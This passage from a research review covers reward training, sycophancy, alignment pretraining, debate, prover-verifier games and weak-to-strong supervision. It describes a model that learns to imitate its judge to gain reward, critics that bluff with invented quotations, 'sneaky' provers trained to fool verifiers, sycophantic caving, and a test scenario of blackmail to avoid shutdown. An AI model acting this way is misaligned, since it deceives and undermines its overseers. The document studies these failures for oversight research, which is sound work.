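A second experiment tested how much pretraining a new subject needs. The same arithmetic can appear in stories about zoo animals or about teachers in schools. Zhang and colleagues made one kind of story rare in pretraining and included only its simplest problems, which had two operations. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reward training failed to carry the model's skills over to that kind of story, even though half of the reward-training problems used it. At 1%, or about 100 million of 10 billion tokens, the model learned to solve such problems with as many as 20 operations.

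These models learned to combine operations they could already perform into longer chains. Whether that counts as new behaviour depends partly on the definition, but the pass@128 results show that the pretrained model could not build these chains reliably even with 128 attempts per problem.

### Choosing between known strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied the strategies a model uses to solve a problem. They gave the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic on 11 numbers disguised by unfamiliar symbols. In half the problems, the model had to carry out a list of operations on a known number, which suits working forwards through the list. In the other half, it had to recover the starting number from the result, which suits undoing the operations one at a time.

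Before reward training, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model, each on 2,048 worked examples. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. All three got about 80% of short problems right. The forward version, for example, solved nearly all the problems that suited its strategy and 60–65% of the others. The mixed version had learned both strategies but applied one at random.

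Their scores then diverged during reward training on longer problems. The forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, while the mixed version learned which strategy to use for which problem and reached at least 95% in all three runs. Unlike the training in *Echo Chamber*, this training didn't limit the model to one approach, because neither strategy was best for every problem. The models also got better at carrying out the strategies they already had, but only when the reward-training problems were harder than the fine-tuning examples.

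Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies during reward training, which supports the view that it selects among strategies the model already has. But the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used 1,024 problems, so longer training might have produced a new one. The existing strategies also came from fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that a model needs varied strategies before reward training, but it doesn't show that they must come from pretraining.

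### A robot that learned to pick up plates

The clearest case of a new skill comes from robotics. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm and hand to pick up simple shapes, such as cylinders and cuboids, and move them into a given position. They call this stage pretraining, although it is reinforcement learning on one general task. They then trained the same policy on new tasks.

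When learning to put a peg into a hole, the policy refined grasps it already had. Plates are larger and flatter than the shapes it had practised on, so the pretrained policy could reach for a plate, but none of its grasps worked. Further reinforcement learning taught it to pick plates up, and to flip an upside-down plate and grasp it again. A version that relied on camera images put the plate in a rack in six out of ten trials on a real robot.

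Pretraining still contributed a lot. The pretrained policy's failed grasps began near useful points of contact, which gave reward training something to improve. On the peg task, most runs that started from random weights stalled below level 6 of a 50-level curriculum, even after billions of simulated steps. Reward training could also easily destroy pretrained skills. With the ordinary learning rate, success fell to zero within a few updates, and only a much lower rate prevented this.

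The robot could also earn partial reward for failed attempts, which language models often cannot. In the pretraining task, for instance, the reward grew as the hand approached the object and as the object approached its goal. A program that checks only a language model's final answer gives every failed attempt the same reward. This difference may be one reason new skills are easier to find in robotics, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

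### When random rewards improve a model

If reward training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, the reward might not need to carry much information. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on standard mathematics tests even when rewards were random or given for wrong answers.

Random rewards should have no effect on average. For an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, a basic algorithm changes the weights in proportion to $(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where $r$ is the reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward for the group, and the last factor is the change that makes $y$ more likely. If a coin toss decides $r$, the reward is independent of the answer, so

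$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[r-\bar r]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=0 .$$

The changes cancel out on average but not in every run. Practical algorithms also limit, or *clip*, large changes. Shao and colleagues suggested that this favours answers the model was already likely to give.

Another explanation is that Qwen had memorized the tests. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, gave models only part of a question and checked whether they could complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math showed signs of memorization on the MATH-500 test, while Llama and OLMo models did not. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen also became more confident of the correct MATH-500 answers while getting worse at predicting the text as a whole. It improved only slightly on a test that had not leaked into its training data. Qwen's large gains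 on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence that random rewards improve reasoning.

#### Two checkpoints with the same answers and rewards

Memorization can't explain every case. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2. One came from the end of pretraining. The other came 5 billion tokens into *midtraining*, a later stage in which developers continue pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, so that both received exactly the same answers with the same rewards. They ran every combination 16 times, with these accuracies in percent and gains in percentage points:

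| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Midtraining | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Midtraining | Midtraining | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The jump from 13.5% to 80% is unrepresentative. That single run gained 66.5 of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained together, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The gains in the bottom row are spread across more runs, since the average gain would still be nearly 12 points without the best run.

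Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that more accurate models gain more from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. That can't explain the difference between the checkpoints in this experiment, because both learned from the same wrong answers. The difference must come from the checkpoints themselves, though the experiment doesn't identify what midtraining changed. Memorization remains a good explanation for Qwen's results on leaked tests.

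Another test suggests that the prompt helps bring out an existing skill. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, the accuracy of a checkpoint from later in midtraining rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

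Even with correct rewards, a checkpoint's score before reward training poorly predicted how much it could improve. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Neither correct nor random rewards helped checkpoints from early in pretraining much. Correct rewards worked on later checkpoints, but random rewards produced large gains only on checkpoints taken after midtraining had begun. Researchers who want to attribute an improvement to what a reward measures should therefore repeat the training with random rewards and report the average result as well as the best.

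### Sycophancy before and after reward training

A program can check arithmetic answers, but for alignment it matters more whether later training creates tendencies such as sycophancy. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a simple form of sycophancy. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user writing "I think the answer is B", and measured how often the model *caved*, their term for giving up a correct answer for the suggested one.

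Gupta and colleagues found that much of the mechanism behind sycophancy exists before preference training, which is commonly said to teach it because people prefer agreement. Most pretrained models changed their answers to agree with a cue in plain text, before any training as an assistant. Four kinds of cue relied largely on the same few *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier words into later ones. In three models, undoing the cue's effect on eight of these heads reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, while doing the same to random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Copying the pretrained model's weights for these heads into an assistant barely changed its sycophancy, so the assistant's training had not put the behaviour in those heads.

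Pretrained models seem to give in to misleading cues less in chat format, but mainly because they rarely answer correctly in that format. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading cues, made it give in as much as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

Adding a single steering vector to the pretrained model had much the same effect as fine-tuning. The vector was the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer minus the pretrained model's. With it, the pretrained model gave the suggested wrong answer on 87% of 120 test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random vector did not increase this rate. However, when no answer was suggested, the pretrained model with the steering vector was right on only 40% of the items, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model, so part of the effect may come from a general loss of accuracy. The vector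 also came from supervised fine-tuning, so this result can't show what reinforcement learning does.

Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which uses rewards that a program can check. In 12 of 13 tests, misleading cues had a stronger effect after this stage. In two models, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints, and each checkpoint moved 61–73% of the way towards the other's susceptibility to a suggested answer. Reward training apparently strengthened a tendency that pretraining had created. This need not happen with every training recipe, since Meta's own assistant, built on the same pretrained Llama model, was less susceptible than one of the reward-trained models.

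### Pretraining on text about aligned AI

If later training mostly strengthens what is already there, developers might get safer assistants by changing the pretraining data, as the persona selection model would suggest. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

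The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. On questions related to the artificial documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. This fell to 31% with filtering and 9% with documents about well-behaved AI, and rose to 51% with documents about badly behaved AI. On questions unrelated to the documents, those about well-behaved AI still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI had no effect. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model may have had no strong preference between the two actions, which would make it easier to influence.

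Much of the benefit of pretraining on good examples survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning on conversations and on preferred and rejected answers. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Introducing the good examples early made little difference. In one comparison after later training, the rate was 13.2% when they ran throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. After the same fine-tuning, even the model pretrained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one.

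These results come from choices between two written options, and the later training included no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, addressed both limitations. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same artificial documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Documents about good and bad AI still pushed the two-choice answers in opposite directions, though by less. The two sets of documents produced no consistent difference in more realistic conversations, and neither had a clear effect when the model acted as an agent.

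Anthropic had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude and on stories about AI systems that follow them. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained principles and a character in detail, while OpenAI's described fictional choices. OpenAI also left safety training out of the later stages, so nothing there reinforced what the documents had taught.

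Reinforcement learning can also improve values more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. Good behaviour therefore doesn't have to come from special pretraining documents, though this model had still been pretrained.

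#### When later training conflicts with the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the two kinds of training conflict. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about either the charter or profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

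When the charter and profit later pointed to different crews, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The models interpreted the same examples differently because they had trained on different documents. But when 164 of the 8,192 decisions in the last training stage favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite the very large amount of text it had trained on earlier.

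Replacing the fine-tuning examples with rewards also weakened the documents' influence. In a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, charter documents increased charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. This happened even though reinforcement learning never rewarded a decision that favoured profit over the charter. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

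Most of these results come from one run each in a simple artificial setting, and companies may have better methods. The results still suggest that talking to a model may not show whether the effects of good pretraining have lasted. In conversation, the charter model that had seen the 164 contrary decisions knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the one that had not.

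## Debate and proof games, from small networks to language models

Reward training needs a judge that can tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can do this for arithmetic, but a person or model judging a long proof or a large piece of software may miss serious mistakes. In such cases, two AI systems can debate the answer in front of a less capable judge. The judge and the debaters can have different starting points, so what each must already have learned is a separate question.

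### The game and the complexity argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and both debaters learn by playing it many times. After training, a developer can use the answers without running the debate. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

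One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a hundred. There are 25 primes up to 100, and Alice claims 26. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. There are 15 up to 50, so if she reports that half correctly, she has to claim 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After at most seven splits they are arguing about one number, perhaps 91, which Alice must call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and Bob wins. For primes up to a billion, 30 splits would be enough.

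Complexity theory makes this more general. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$ and the debaters' statements $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1 ,$$

meaning that she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. Suppose the judge works in polynomial time, so that its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If it checks a single answer with no opponent, it can settle the problems in the class NP. With a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also includes, for example, perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves.

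The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and that someone has chosen a suitable judge for the problem. It doesn't cover how a network represents a question or learns to argue, so we can't use it to determine whether the debaters need pretraining. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The argument does depend on the judge's accuracy, though. If the judge thinks 91 is prime, Alice wins with a false answer, however well Bob plays.

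### A debate about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They first trained the judge, a small image network, to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It got 59.4% right, and they did not train it further.

In the debate, both players see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. The honest player names the correct digit and the liar names another. They take turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits its network scores higher. The players can't lie about a pixel's value, but they can choose pixels that mislead the judge.

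The judge was the only part of the experiment that learned, and it learned from digit images alone. A search algorithm chose both players' moves by trying 10,000 continuations per move and using the judge's network to evaluate how each would end. The researchers told the honest player which digit was correct.

The results depend on whether the liar has to commit to one wrong digit before the first pixel. Accuracies are in percent:

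| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The often-quoted rise from 59.4% to 88.9% combines two effects. With random pixels, the correct digit must outscore all nine others on the same six pixels. The same rule applies when the liar may change digit, so the rise to 74.4% comes from letting the players choose the pixels. When the liar must commit to a digit, the researchers play a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and count the image as a success only if the honest player wins all nine. Accuracy still rises to 88.9% because the honest player can pick the pixels that best refute one known lie in each game.

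The judge had to be able to recognize digits from a few scattered points. If it had random weights, its score for "four" would be no more related to fours than its score for "nine", and telling the truth would give no advantage. Across many such judges, with each player moving first equally often, the honest player would win half the games against any given lie.

The judge's limits also determined which lies worked. The easiest lies were passing off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not show the judge the gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

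A judge that follows fixed rules does not need to learn. Irving and colleagues note that AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, fits the debate model if the rules of Go act as judge. Two players who disagree about the best move can play on, and even a novice can score the finished game. AlphaZero's network started from random weights, and Irving and colleagues expect that debaters can start this way too, because at first each needs only to beat an equally poor opponent.

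### Provers and verifiers trained together

In the digit experiment, the judge never adapted to the debaters. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a single *prover* and a *verifier* together. The prover sends one message and always tries to get the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is true. The verifier tries to give the correct answer and learns from correct labels. In a good outcome, a prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one.

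In one of their tasks, each image is 10 by 10 pixels and contains one small plus sign, either red or blue. The prover sees the whole image and always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only parts of the image and uses the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, to decide where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if it was blue. If the plus was red, the prover sent the position of whatever looked most like a blue one, and the verifier rejected the claim.

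For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained another pair in which the prover was rewarded for helping the verifier answer correctly. They then froze both verifiers and tested them in two ways, by training the provers further to get a "yes" every time and by adjusting the numbers in the messages directly. The verifier trained against an adversary scored 1.0 against the improved prover and 0.99 against the adjusted messages. The verifier trained with a helpful prover scored 0.0 on both tests.

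The captions of the paper's tables call this score specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which fits. The tables also label it precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. That can't be right, because the cooperative verifier accepted every true claim, so some of its "yes" answers were correct. It also accepted every false claim. A cooperative prover can signal the answer in an agreed code, so its verifier has no reason to check the image.

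In a simpler task, the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and is trained to make the verifier answer 1. It can send a truthful message or one of several meaningless ones, but it can't send "1" when it sees 0. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, leads the verifier to accept only the message "1". This holds from any starting point that gives every permitted message some probability, if the learning rates are suitable. The players can therefore start with random strategies and need no earlier training. If the prover instead commits to a strategy first and the verifier adapts to it, the prover learns to send only meaningless messages.

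The networks in the image task learned only from these small images, but Anil and colleagues gave the prover 100 steps of training before the game began. In that time it learned to recognize the colour of the plus with about 80% accuracy. They say this early training made the game much faster to learn but was not essential, and that too much of it made the result worse. They also built the verifier with a mechanism that moves its view to a position given in the message, so it did not have to learn to follow directions. The reported figures come from the best of four runs.

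### The same games on graphs and on code

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) compared several of these games, first on small specialized networks and then on language models. In the small experiment, the verifier sees two graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, and must decide whether they are the same graph drawn differently. The researchers chose the graphs and the verifier's size so that the verifier could not always tell on its own.

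In the game that worked best, the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask a single prover for the matching point in the other. If the graphs are the same, the prover can always find a match. Verifiers in this game learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. Neither debate between two provers nor the one-message game of Anil and colleagues brought any improvement. The verifier can't ask questions in the one-message game, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the questioning strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

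Interaction helped most with mid-sized verifiers, which could not solve the task alone but could learn to use the prover's replies. The smallest verifiers could not solve the task even with help, and the largest needed little help.

In the second experiment, the verifier judged whether a Python program did what its description required. GPT-4o models were the provers and GPT-4o-mini models the verifiers. Each problem in the dataset had a correct program and one in which GPT-4o-mini had planted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned both models over eight rounds of play. Every game made the verifier somewhat more accurate than training it alone did, and the two question-asking games improved its accuracy most, by about 11%.

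GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had broad pretraining and were then trained as assistants. The graph networks process only graphs, so they can't have had broad pretraining on language. The main text doesn't specify whether they started from random weights or were pretrained on graphs.

The game that did best in the small experiment, on graphs, also did best on code. Debate failed on graphs but helped modestly on code, so the small experiment would have been misleading about debate. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the failure mainly to the graph puzzle, which has a simple solution that suits one particular game. The two experiments differ in task as well as in whether the models were pretrained, so comparing them can't show what pretraining contributed.

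In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to varying the amount of pretraining. They trained a prover from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in either a helpful role or a "sneaky" one, which was rewarded for convincing but wrong solutions. They used the problems' correct answers to train a smaller verifier from the same family to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

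Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the resulting provers were weak and their solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check solutions, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, possibly because a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes.

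Among the smaller verifiers, those with more compute were harder to fool. After the initial round, none of the three attacks tested could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks kept working until the fourth round on a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Compute combines model size and the amount of training text, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

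### Debate as a training method for language models

Most debate experiments with language models only measure whether a debate helps the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure progress.

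In the baseline, a form of AI feedback, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the reward is the share of votes in favour. In debate, a second copy of the model, Bob, writes a short criticism before the judge votes. If the solver, Alice, gets reward $r$, Bob gets $1-r$. Both roles use the same weights, and training improves both.

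The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting text that imitated the judge or Bob, and was doing so in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the judge's ability to recognize correct answers held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

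Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training with the true answers. Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as "45% performance gap recovered". That gap starts from the baseline, a model trained on the judge's verdicts, whereas it usually starts from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. Lasting accuracy matters more in practice than peak accuracy, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training. However, some of the delay in exploiting the judge may have come from slower learning, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

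Bob had to learn as well, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. But without a word limit, Bob exploited the judge's preference for long texts, writing longer and longer criticisms and winning almost every time, so the researchers capped criticisms at 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

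The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then exploited the judge faster. Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to Bob made the weakened judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the extra turn had not helped.

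Another test gave Bob the correct answers during training. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when the task was to convince the frozen judge of the correct verdict. Bob had the necessary ability, but it had little effect on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that these verdicts were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to sway.

The experiment started from pretrained models. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own, slightly more than the solver could at the start of training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can protect a capable judge from being exploited, but it doesn't test a judge that can barely follow the argument.

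### Which judges benefit

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of pretrained models without training them further. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this debate setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

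Their main score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, according to a review of transcripts:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks: consultancy, then debate (%) |
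|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2 | +14.0 | 99, 98 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0 | +1.4 | 82, 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67, 53 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100, 100 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | +14.0 | 88, 91 |

Debate helped in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the pairs where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because accepting a wrong solution reinforces the mistake.

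Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five critic-judge pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once there was a critic. Because both conditions held or failed together, we can't tell from five pairs which matters more. A single criticism worked as well as a longer exchange, though this might be different in training.

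The table also suggests that a judge doesn't need to solve the problem itself to benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet debate helped it greatly. Checking a proposed rule against a puzzle's examples is easier than finding the rule. Among the programming judges, though, the one that benefited was also the best solver, so solving ability may still matter there.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people with models on 100 questions about little-known science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false general belief about the topic. The models in this comparison had no beliefs assigned to them. These are the accuracies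 in percent:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The percentages for people are consistent with 38 of 92 being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

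The title is too sweeping. Debate helped GPT-5.2, and most of the other large models started near 90%, with little room to improve. When Carro and colleagues used prompts to give half the models false beliefs, the models started near 50%, as the people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while three other large models did not change significantly. The contrast with people is clearer for the three small open models, none of which improved significantly under any condition.

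A judge that can't weigh arguments may be more accurate without debate. Gemma chose the correct statement 72% of the time without arguments, but did no better than chance after reading well-written arguments for both sides.

### How much the judge must know

Irving and colleagues infer from the complexity argument that there is a threshold of judging ability. Above it, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, and they leave open whether people are above it. One can state a minimum condition for training. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. On average, a solver then earns

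$$a-b$$

more for being correct. An untrained judge's verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, so on average this difference is zero and training can't teach the solver to be right. It would still teach something. A frozen random network responds to the same text in the same way every time, so the debaters would learn to write whatever strings it happens to score highly.

The difference has to be positive at the start and stay positive for the solutions that the solver learns to write. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the difference was initially large enough for accuracy to improve, but it shrank as the model learned to imitate the judge. Adding a critic slowed this decline.

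Irving and colleagues suggest combining several judges by majority vote if one is not good enough. This also requires judges who are right more often than not. If 11 judges err independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time, but this falls to about 37% if each judge is right only 45% of the time. Copies of one model don't err independently, which may be why Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from increasing panels of Claude judges from three to seven.

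Other comparisons of judges suggest a similar threshold. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that in debates about common misconceptions, judges with greater general ability did better, but debaters with greater general ability did not. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while the stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. Following an agreed argument is apparently easier for weak judges than choosing between opposing ones. Cooperative formats still call for caution, because Anil and colleagues' cooperative verifier had no defence once its partner stopped cooperating.

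Debate doesn't always add much above the threshold. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters "but not too weak". A good judge may not need the help, as with the largest graph verifiers.

This evidence supports part of the claim that debate's dependence on pretraining comes mainly from the judge. Debaters in the digit game needed no learning because they could use search instead, with a limited number of pixels to reveal and the judge's network to evaluate every outcome. The judge, however, had to learn about digits first. Networks trained from scratch on one task can learn to be verifiers, so even the judge doesn't need broad pretraining if the task is narrow.

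The claim is too strong for debates in language. Random debaters would produce strings of unrelated tokens, and a judge would have no basis for choosing between them, as with the first comparisons in preference learning. Better debaters also help a judge whose ability stays the same. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), non-expert judges became more accurate when skilled people replaced weaker AI debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges also became more accurate when the debaters were models trained to win. Elasky and colleagues found that critics were useful only if they recognized correct solutions better than the judge did.

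Broad pretraining lets a judge follow arguments on subjects it was never specifically trained to judge. None of these experiments isolates the effect of pretraining, because the language-model judges also differ in size and later training. An experiment could isolate it by showing the same finished debates to successive pretraining checkpoints of a single model, including the one with random weights, and fitting a small output layer to each so that it can give a verdict. Each checkpoint would also need to judge the answers without the debate, to separate learning to use arguments from learning more facts.

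## Weak-to-strong training across pretraining checkpoints

Debate is meant to make a weak judge's verdicts more accurate, whereas weak-to-strong training uses a weak supervisor's labels despite their mistakes and relies on a more capable model to learn the task without copying every mistake. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the human supervisors.

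### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct labels for a task, then use it to label new examples. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This copy's score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision.

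The main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}} .$$

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

With unlimited weak labels, a capable student would learn to predict exactly what the supervisor would answer, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues attribute their positive PGRs to pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether code does what the user asked, so the weak labels only have to indicate which distinction the researchers want.

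They tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What raised the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
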